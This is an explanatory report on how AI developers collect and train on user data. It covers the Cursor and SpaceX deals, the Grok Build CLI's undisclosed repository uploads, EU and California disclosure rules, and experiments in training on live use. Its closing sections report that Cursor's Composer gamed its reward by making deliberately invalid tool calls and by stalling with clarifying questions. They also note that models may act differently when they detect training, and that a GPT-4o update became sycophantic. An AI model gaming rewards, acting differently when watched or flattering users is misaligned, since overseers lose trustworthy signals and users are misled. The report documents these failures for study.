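During the summer, Cursor was also developing Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August. In the weeks before the launch, Cursor engineers noticed a potential problem, and staff investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation doesn't establish that SpaceX received such data or trained on it, but it suggests that Cursor's engineers couldn't immediately tell where the data had gone. Cursor's users face a related difficulty because Privacy Mode protects code in the editor, while Grok Bot has "its own data flows".

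SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) promised more capable models at lower cost and again said nothing about user data. The two companies kept working together after the sale, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later model they trained from a larger base model, with a longer reinforcement learning run weighted toward problems that take many hours. It doesn't mention user data either, so any claim that Grok 4.7 learned from new Cursor sessions would be a guess.

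Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

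Model providers have their own reason to worry about what an operator stores, because the stored data could be used for distillation. If a programmer uses an OpenAI model in Cursor with Privacy Mode off, the record of the session can contain the model's responses as well as the programmer's requests, so training on the record could mean training on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of doing this, and neither Cursor nor SpaceXAI has specified which models produced the agents' side of the sessions used to train Grok 4.5.

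The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived. On December 2, just after SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, the companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections around how others can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. These protections are for OpenAI, and the editor's users had no comparable chance to renegotiate when its owner changed, though they could turn on Privacy Mode or leave.

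### Whole repositories in the cloud

SpaceX had already used the name Grok Build for a different product, a coding agent that programmers run from the command line. In July 2026, a separate dispute about data began over this older tool.

Over the weekend of July 11, a pseudonymous researcher, cereblab, reported that xAI's Grok Build CLI was uploading entire repositories to the company's cloud storage. *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) describes the test. cereblab planted files with unique markers in a test repository, recorded the tool's traffic, and told the agent to reply "OK" and not open any files. The tool uploaded the repository anyway, as a single file. The upload included a marked file that the agent had no reason to read, along with the project's full history of changes. The same test on a second, unrelated repository gave the same result.

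In an earlier run, cereblab had used a repository of about 12 gigabytes filled with random data. The tool exchanged requests with the model over one channel and uploaded the repository over another, which made the two easy to compare:

- to the model: 196,705 bytes
- to storage: 5,476,083,317 bytes, or about 27,800 times as much

The upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording, so the true ratio would have been higher. The model can't have needed these files for its answer, because it never received them.

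This kind of upload can expose more than a project's current code. A password deleted from a file may remain in the change history, where the tool would have collected it. After the agent read a file of fake passwords, the tool also sent the file's contents unmasked. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran the tool in a home directory and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database and "my documents, photos, videos, everything".

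Accounts from two users support the report. In The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*, they said their logs showed what looked like uploads of private repositories. Competing tools evidently work without such uploads. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in cereblab's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent the files they opened but no copy of the repository. Google's Gemini tool sent no copy while idle, but it hit a usage limit before it could finish a realistic task.

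SpaceXAI stopped the uploads within days by changing a setting on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the company said it never kept code from customers with zero data retention, and Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. He also wrote that allowing the uploads "would be appreciated". CyberInsider reported that the company later acknowledged retaining coding data by default during the early beta for users without zero data retention. The company said it had ended this on July 12, and it published the tool's source code.

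SpaceXAI had not said how many people the uploads affected, how long it had kept the data, whether anyone had looked at it, how customers could check that it was gone, or why it wanted whole repositories. Its storage area was called "grok-code-session-traces", and records of coding sessions are useful for finding bugs and testing models as well as for training them. cereblab stated that the recordings prove the data was uploaded and stored, but not that it was used for training.

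### Stopping training and stopping collection

"Improve the model", the setting people switch off to keep their data out of training, was off when cereblab recovered the marked file. The tool still uploaded the whole repository. The company may well have honoured the setting by leaving repositories uploaded this way out of its training data, but a user who had switched it off to keep code private would have misunderstood what it did.

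A company decides separately what data its software sends from a user's computer, what data it keeps, and what data it trains on. A setting may control only one of these decisions.

| Setting | Training | Storage | What leaves the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's training opt-out | Stops it | Stops collection for training from then on | Requests and the code they need |
| Cursor's Privacy Mode | Stops it | Stops storage by model providers, with exceptions | Requests and the code they need |
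| "Improve the model" switched off in Grok Build's command-line tool, July 2026 | Stops it, under company policy | No effect in cereblab's test | Whole repositories, until the company stopped the uploads |
| The same tool's privacy command | Leaves less data to train on | Turns off retention | No block on what the tool sends |

Companies can also keep data without training on it. Axios notes that Anthropic began keeping user data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days to support safety work, even though several enterprise customers had zero-data-retention agreements. If a user asks Cursor to index a project for searching, it uploads the files in small pieces and turns each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cursor discards the readable text but may keep the embeddings, file names and hashes, which are short codes computed from the files.

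Outsiders can check what data an application collects much more easily than whether the company trains on it. cereblab found out what Grok Build sent by using a laptop, a free recording program and some planted files. No similar test would show whether a repository had entered a training run, because training happens inside the company. Users therefore have to trust the company to apply a training opt-out, unless their data never leaves their computer.

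A company that stores data may also later change its terms, lose the data to an attacker or get a new owner. Contracts and privacy law limit what a new owner may do with the data, but these risks don't arise if the company never keeps it. Even the fix at SpaceXAI depended on a switch that the company controlled. The Hacker News reported that a separate analysis of a later version of the tool found the upload code still in place, so the company could have turned uploads back on without an update.

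### The case for training on real use

Operators argue that real use teaches a model things it can't learn elsewhere. GitHub built its first Copilot models from public data and code samples that people wrote for the purpose. Public code consists mostly of finished files, with little record of the vague requests, failed attempts, error messages and corrections that led to them. Cursor makes a similar argument for Grok 4.5, which it says learned "both from existing software and from how agents work inside a codebase".

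After GitHub added Microsoft employees' interactions to Copilot's training data, it saw "increased acceptance rates in multiple languages", meaning that programmers accepted a larger share of Copilot's suggestions. GitHub infers from this that data from a wider range of people would help with a wider range of tasks. That is plausible, because Microsoft's staff work on particular products with particular tools, and students and hobbyists will ask for different things.

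The evidence is weak, however. GitHub published neither the size of the increase nor a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of other new data. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean the code is better. And the data came from a company's own employees, so it supports the claim that real interactions are useful, but not that GitHub needs to collect them from everyone who doesn't object.

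A better argument for an opt-out default, which GitHub doesn't make, is that it reduces selection bias. If only volunteers contribute, the model learns from people who may be more enthusiastic about AI or less worried about their code than most programmers. Some bias remains in Copilot's case, because businesses are exempt and the people who opt out are probably unusual too.

Operators also point to benefits for users. GitHub promises more accurate and secure suggestions and better bug detection, and says that people who opt out will keep all the same features. People who opt out therefore benefit from the data of those who don't, so a well-informed user has little personal reason to take part.

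### Consent and ownership

The simplest objection to the command-line tool was that its users had neither agreed to the uploads nor been told about them, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* pointed out. cereblab found that xAI's consumer policy disclosed that data was used to improve models, but found no description of the repository uploads in the tool's installation and quick-start material. Someone who knew the general policy might still not have known that the tool was copying a whole project.

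GitHub gave much better notice. It announced the change a month ahead, listed the data involved and let users opt out. The dispute there is over whether silence should count as agreement. In the European Economic Area and the UK, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets a company process personal data without consent as long as the person's rights don't outweigh the company's interests. Users can still object.

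Consent is harder to interpret when the data helps another company. People who used Cursor with Privacy Mode off had accepted terms that let Cursor train its models. Some may have been happy to improve their own editor but much less happy to improve Grok. When Cursor began sharing prompts with model providers, it exempted older accounts, which shows that it can take account of what people originally signed up for. Neither company has said whether it made a similar distinction when choosing the data for Grok 4.5.

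Many programmers also don't own the code they work on. GitHub tells users they keep ownership of their content, but the licence they grant lets GitHub and its affiliates train on it. If a freelancer with a Copilot Pro plan copies a client's code into a personal repository and asks for help with it, GitHub's exemption for enterprise-owned repositories doesn't apply, and the freelancer may have granted a licence that only the client had the right to give. The client has no Copilot setting to change and may never find out about it.

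Some institutions have responded with their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows staff to use Copilot on university code only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages, unless they turn off training on a personal plan and get written approval first. The university can enforce this only if it knows which plan each programmer is using, and a personal subscription on a personal laptop is easy to miss.

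## What developers disclose, and what audits and laws require

Most of what outsiders know about training data comes from documents that developers publish. Developers usually release a model card, which some call a system card, with each new model. Since August 2025, EU law has also required a public summary of the training data. In these documents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI have confirmed that they train on data from users. None states what share of its training data came from users, and only SpaceXSI links any application's data to a stage of training.

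### System cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, lists information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the model's training data. This wording puts ChatGPT users and hired raters in one category, so a reader can't tell how much came from either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" and doesn't mention users.

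OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated the day before the card, confirms that the company still trained the model on data from people's interactions with its products.

Anthropic's cards changed in a similar way. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic listed data from Claude users who had "opted in" to training. In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, but doesn't mention users. Yet in its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, released between those two cards, Anthropic confirms that it used their data. Anthropic might not have used such data for Fable 5.1, but given the OpenAI example, its omission from the card is poor evidence of that.

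Even the older wording is ambiguous about who "opted in." Claude.ai had switched in September 2025 to terms that allow training unless users turn the setting off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. The phrase might therefore include people who left the setting on, or only those who had agreed under the earlier rules.

Both Anthropic cards identify workers hired through data-work platforms, whose tasks include "preference selection", as one source of judgments. Neither gives the share of judgments that came from these workers, from users or from AI models.

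Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is more explicit about users, listing both data from users of Google products and "user interactions with the model". It also lists "human-preference data" among the material for post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, but does not identify whose preferences these were. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier card. Gemini 4 Argon has a separate card, listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, so the older statements may not apply to Google's newest models.

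OpenAI discloses more about testing on user traffic than about training on it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and counted how many of the new responses broke OpenAI's rules. It used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improvement. It also tested both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra on cases that represent difficult conversations from live use, chosen around what its existing models handled badly. Live use therefore helps determine which failures OpenAI measures and probably which ones it fixes. OpenAI doesn't say whether the live data behind these tests includes API traffic.

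### The EU's two questions about users

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using an official template. This duty began on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Enforcement started a year later.

In the template, a provider answers yes or no to whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model, and to whether it trained the model on data from users of its other services or products. A provider that answers yes describes the services in general terms and ticks the types of content, such as text or images. It doesn't have to report how much user data it used, at which stage, or whether it used people's prompts, their judgments or both.

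The template requires developers to give the total size of their training data, but only as a range. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all ticked for recent models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting such broad ranges instead of exact figures. Even an exact total would reveal little about preference training, because that stage uses little data. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, of which 30 billion come from users. User data is then 0.2 percent of the total, but if all of it went into a 40-billion-token preference stage, it would make up 75 percent of that stage.

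In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered no to the question about interactions with the model and yes to the one about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. Read alone, the "no" would wrongly suggest that the training data contained no user conversations. The answers probably differ because OpenAI collected the data by August 6 and released the model on September 3, so the conversations in the training set would have been with older models.

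The "no" could also become outdated, because OpenAI applies the summary to later releases of the model, and some of those might be trained on conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself. Providers that continue training must update their summaries every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

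Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers yes to both questions, although Anthropic published it on the day of the model's release. The summary mentions employees' use of internal model versions, which could explain the first "yes". OpenAI and Anthropic may do much the same thing but have interpreted the question differently. Anthropic also gives more detail on feedback. If a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, reports a bug or otherwise allows the use of their data, their chats and coding sessions "may be used in model training".

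Neither summary makes clear whether requests from other companies' applications were used. OpenAI refers to "individuals using products such as ChatGPT, and Codex". Organisations that share API traffic in return for free tokens aren't individuals using ChatGPT, but "such as" doesn't exclude them. Anthropic doesn't name the services.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names chats with Gemini Apps as an example of the user data that Google trains on, but doesn't mention the unpaid API tier, whose traffic Google's terms let it use. The sentence about user data describes how Google trains "AI models" in general. Google used the same sentence in its summary for Gemma 4, a different family of models, so readers can't tell from it what went into either family.

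The most informative summary comes from SpaceXSI, then spelled SpacexAI. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on August 12 to cover Grok 4.6, says the company made the newer model through "additional post-training and fine-tuning" of the older one, using data that included "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Cursor's July description of its contribution to Grok 4.5 left it unclear whether any of the data was used late in training, but the summary shows that some was for Grok 4.6. This doesn't prove that the data was used for preference training, because post-training also includes imitating good examples and practising tasks that a computer can check.

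This statement is easy to miss because it appears in a general description of the text data. The user data section still names only Grok, perhaps because SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed two days after the update. Data from a partner's application could instead belong under private datasets from third parties, but SpacexAI wrote "Not applicable" in the field for publicly known datasets of this kind.

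| Developer | Documents | User data confirmed | Products named | Share | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card and EU summary | In the summary only | ChatGPT, Codex | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 card; Opus 5 EU summary | In the Opus 5 summary only | None; "chats and coding session data" | Not given | Not given |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro card and EU summary | In both | Gemini Apps | Not given | Not given |
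| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.6 EU summary | Yes | Grok; Cursor, outside the user-data part | Not given | Post-training or fine-tuning for Cursor data only |

The documents in the table do not show whether any request from an outside company's application was used to train GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3 Pro. They also do not show which countries or languages the users' data came from, how each developer chose among millions of conversations, or whether it limited how much one customer could contribute, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

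### What the audits measured

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, checks how well developers fill in the EU template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which grades each summary on transparency and usefulness. In the lab's *Methodology*, "transparency" means that the information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and "usefulness" means that the people affected can act on it.

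AI Accountability Lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Grok 4.5 two Cs. The only summary with two A+ grades comes from Pleias, a small French developer. The lab also has a preliminary list of 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The grades cover each summary as a whole, not user data specifically, but the lab's notes on its *Claude Opus 5* page do criticize Anthropic for not listing the services that collected user data.

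Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more than the EU template. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, and the average score was about 41. The 2024 average was 58, but the indicators and the set of companies both changed between the two editions, so the drop doesn't measure a change in the companies' behavior.

Under one closely relevant indicator, a developer gets a point for naming the five largest sources, by volume, of usage data from its own products that it used to build the model. An honest answer would show whether API traffic supplied more of this data than chat, without revealing the amount of either. Like DeepSeek, Google did not get the point in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, and neither did xAI in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*. The xAI report quotes a passage on the personal information that users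 may type into Grok, but the passage covers what the company might collect, not what it trained on.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, compared the privacy policies and related documents of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The comparison used a list of questions based mainly on California's consumer privacy law. All six developers appeared to train on chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some kept chats indefinitely. The study is careful and covers most of the large US developers, but it concerns people who use the companies' own chatbots. Its findings don't carry over to paid API traffic, which developers usually don't train on by default.

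An August 2026 review of 500 AI companies by Cybernews, a security news site, found that 42 percent didn't mention whether they trained on user data and another 21 percent were vague, leaving about 185 with a clear statement either way. Most of the 500 can't be frontier developers, so the review is probably a better guide to what ordinary AI applications disclose than to what frontier developers do. It doesn't show how many of the 210 companies that didn't mention the subject train on user data. Some may have seen no reason to mention it because they don't train models at all.

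All of this work measures what companies write. A policy can permit training that never happens. A company may also train on data that its policy barely mentions, or break a clear promise by mistake when an engineer copies the wrong table. An auditor couldn't distinguish these cases from the policy alone, and would need access to company records showing which datasets entered each training run, where each one came from, and whether they included conversations from people who had opted out.

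### California's law and the duties of applications

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians. The law lists 12 items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), the collection period, and whether the data includes personal information.

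The 12 items in AB 2013 don't include user interactions. A developer that trained on its customers' conversations would have to disclose them under the items on data sources and personal information, and could do so in a few general words. Like the EU template, AB 2013 doesn't require developers to state each source's share of the data or the training stage that used it.

It is broader than the template in one way, because its definition of training includes testing and validation. It should therefore cover conversations that a company used only to choose between two versions of a model. Both regimes also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. An application operator that fine-tunes such a model on its users' data may have to publish a summary, although in the EU the summary would cover only the data used for the modification.

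Data-protection law creates more specific duties when an application passes on personal data. EU law normally treats the operator of the language-practice app as the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and OpenAI as its processor, as long as OpenAI only answers the learners' messages. If OpenAI also trains a model on the shared traffic for its own benefit, it goes beyond the operator's instructions, becomes a controller for that purpose and needs its own legal basis. The operator needs a legal basis for handing the data over, and has to tell learners who receives it and why.

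The provider also has to inform people whose data it obtained indirectly, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It will often claim this exception, since it may not know who the learners are. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest, the legal basis GitHub relies on for Copilot, can sometimes justify training on personal data. One factor is what people could reasonably expect, and a learner who has never heard of the provider would hardly expect it to train on her description of her family.

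### The FTC's warnings

The US has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 its staff published *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments*, a warning to companies that sell access to models through an API. The staff noted that these companies' constant demand for more data can conflict with their duty to protect customers' data. A provider may break the law if it promises not to train on customer data and secretly does so, wherever the promise appears, or if it leaves out facts that would have affected a customer's decision to buy.

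The FTC can make a company delete models built on improperly obtained data, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. A provider's contract may limit a customer's claim to 12 months of fees, but that limit doesn't bind the FTC.

A month later, FTC staff warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrites its policy to allow training on data it has already collected under a different promise. The main problems are the secrecy and the retroactive effect. GitHub's change to Copilot would be hard to attack on either ground, because GitHub gave a month's notice and started collection afterward. Both warnings were staff blog posts, which explain how the FTC might apply existing law but don't create new rules.

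The FTC can demand internal documents, so it could find out things that auditors of policies can't. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for material on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The privacy documents might let the agency compare the companies' promises with their training records, but there is no public sign that it is focusing on training on API traffic, and it has announced no findings.

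### Why developers say so little

Developers most often cite competition as their reason for withholding training details. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety for not disclosing details of its training data and methods. xAI sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025, arguing among other things that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

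Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A competitor that knew exactly which conversations OpenAI selected, how it filtered them and how much weight it gave each kind could skip months of experiments. Open Future (2024) accepts that companies can't share all training data, but argues that trade secrets shouldn't be "a blanket justification" for withholding information about it.

The argument is much weaker for totals. Suppose OpenAI disclosed that between 10 and 25 percent of the prompts in GPT-6 Astra's preference training came from ChatGPT and less than 1 percent from shared API traffic. Competitors already know that OpenAI has both kinds of data, so they would learn only roughly how useful it finds them. That has some value, but it wouldn't let them copy the method. Companies also seem willing to release such figures when they are flattering. Cursor, for example, advertised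 its "trillions of tokens" on the launch page for Grok 4.5.

Privacy justifies withholding conversations, but it is a weak reason to withhold totals. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI estimated from real ChatGPT conversations that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy, and it did so without exposing anyone's conversations. Very fine breakdowns could identify a customer. If only one company in a small country used a developer's API and the developer reported that country's share, readers could tell whose traffic it was. Developers could avoid this by merging small groups.

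A developer could reasonably keep the weights of individual products secret for security reasons. People could try to manipulate a model by sending it large amounts of misleading feedback, and knowing which product's ratings carry the most weight would help them. A single figure for all user feedback would help them much less, especially since the EU summaries already name some of the products.

Developers could also fairly object that users' influence on a model is hard to measure. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 had learned partly from information that users provided. Some of those users' influence has therefore probably reached GPT-6 Astra through text that no user wrote, and no simple percentage would capture it. A developer could still report the share of data that came directly from users and label it as a minimum.

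## What companies report from training on live use

Companies confirm in model cards and training summaries that they train on user data, but these documents don't describe how the data changes a model. Several companies have published experiments that show the effect. Almost all of these experiments use data from people's activity in the company's own product. The exception is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used prompts from API customers.

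### InstructGPT's customers and raters

Ouyang and colleagues write that they left data from live applications out of InstructGPT's training because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. OpenAI could not easily have shown its notice about training to the end users of another company's application.

Customers wrote a growing share of the prompts as training went on: about 11 percent for the example answers, 80 percent for the reward model and 100 percent for the final stage. Roughly 5,200 customers contributed to the final stage, averaging six prompts each, so few can have come near the limit of 200. The paper's main text gives this limit as 200 per user ID, but an appendix gives it as roughly 200 per organisation. Under a per-user limit, an organisation with 50 users could have contributed up to 10,000 prompts rather than about 200.

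Apart from writing and brainstorming, the most common uses were open questions (12 percent) and chat (8 percent). Code was too rare to have its own category. A language classifier labelled about 96 percent of the data as English, and the researchers think the true share may be 99 percent or higher. Even so, the finished model followed instructions in French and answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3 did. The researchers checked this only with selected examples, but the results suggest that training on one kind of request can change how a model handles others.

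OpenAI hired its raters through Upwork and Scale AI. It used a screening test to select them, partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which responses were better and which texts were sensitive. Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a demographic survey. About 22 percent of the respondents, or about four people, were Filipino, and the same share were Bangladeshi. Another 17 percent were American, and about three quarters of all respondents were under 35.

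The raters agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, but most comparisons had only one rater to save money. A second group of raters, who hadn't taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. Both groups came from the same two hiring companies, though, so this is weak evidence about the wider public.

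OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting uncertainty, and its researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT tended to hedge even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model followed the preferences of the raters, of themselves as the people who wrote the raters' instructions, and of the customers whose prompts they used. They didn't consider those customers representative even of all users of language models, because OpenAI was admitting people from a waitlist that had started with its own employees' contacts. They also warned that a customer and its end users may want different things. For example, a company might want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people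 may not want.

### Cursor's autocomplete model

InstructGPT learned from customers' prompts but not from their judgments, while Cursor uses both. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

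0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance earns −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor chooses how heavily to penalize the model when users reject a suggestion. If the reward were 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection, the model would learn from the same user choices to make a suggestion only when it had at least a 50% chance of being accepted.

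This method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how people would react to the new one. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, updates the model and releases it again. In September 2025, one round of release and collection took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both models received the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 25. Programmers would benefit from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, 54 instead of 75, but they would get about the same amount of useful code.

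### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its model for longer tasks in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer to users of Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.
2. The editor records how programmers respond to it.
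3. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
4. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses.
5. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse.
6. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could use one version in the morning and another in the afternoon.

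Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments. These can copy a programmer's computer fairly well, but their main weakness is that the programmer is much harder to simulate. Live training is meant to fix this. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano also says that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use.

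Live feedback is only one part of Composer's training. According to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor started with an open model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on data that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its editor.

Cursor tested the effect of live training on an earlier version, Composer 1.5, with an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others keep the old one. It reported three changes:

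- edits that stayed in the code: up 2.28 percent
- dissatisfied follow-up messages: down 3.13 percent
- latency, the time users wait: down 10.3 percent

Cursor didn't publish the number of users, the margins of error or the starting rates. If 10 percent of exchanges had previously led to a dissatisfied message, and the fall was relative to that rate, the new rate would be about 9.7 percent, or three fewer dissatisfied messages per 1,000 exchanges. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but Cursor doesn't say how many cycles this test covered. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

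If Cursor's reward depended on whether edits stayed in the code, the test mainly confirms that training raised the number it was meant to raise.

Composer is Cursor's own model, so this feedback doesn't reach the models that OpenAI or Anthropic supply to the editor. Individual users probably contribute more of the feedback than teams, which have Privacy Mode on by default.

### How Composer gamed its reward

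Cursor reported two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the structured commands that Composer sends to other software to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

If success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds on a certain task 30 percent of the time, its average reward for trying is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The model can avoid that loss by making a broken call if such calls never enter the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data and treating them as failures.

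The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than attempting the edit, however many it had already asked. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

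A rise in the share of edits that programmers keep could have hidden this problem. For example, Composer might make 100 edits, of which programmers keep 80. If it skips the ten riskiest, four of which they would have kept, they keep 76 of 90. The share kept rises from 80 to 84 percent, even though programmers get four fewer useful edits.

Cursor argues that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas a real programmer with an unfinished task will object. This is a good argument when the reward takes the objection into account, but in the case of the clarifying questions, the reward evidently didn't account for it enough. Cursor's staff found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and had to correct the reward themselves.

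### Learning from corrections

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion gives a model little information about what would have been better. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model on the text that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually wrote instead of the suggestions.

When the completion model makes a suggestion, their system records the code immediately before and after the cursor as markers. It then tracks the text between the markers until the programmer moves to another file or changes the markers. The system treats the text there at that point as the correct answer. Another AI model trims it to a length that a programmer could check in a few seconds, and the completion model learns to produce the trimmed version.

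The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. The improvement extended to users outside Tencent and kept growing as the researchers added data. The reported gain is much larger than Composer's, but the two companies measured different things, and Tencent started from a model trained on static data.

The method relies on programmers to fix mistakes because they are responsible for the result. They often do, but a programmer may also miss a mistake or give up halfway, and the system could then train the model on flawed or unfinished code. Dong and colleagues use an AI model to check the examples, which should catch some of these cases.

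### The GPT-4o update

Flattery doesn't make a program run, but users may reward it in conversation. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

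OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, each with its own weight. This update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

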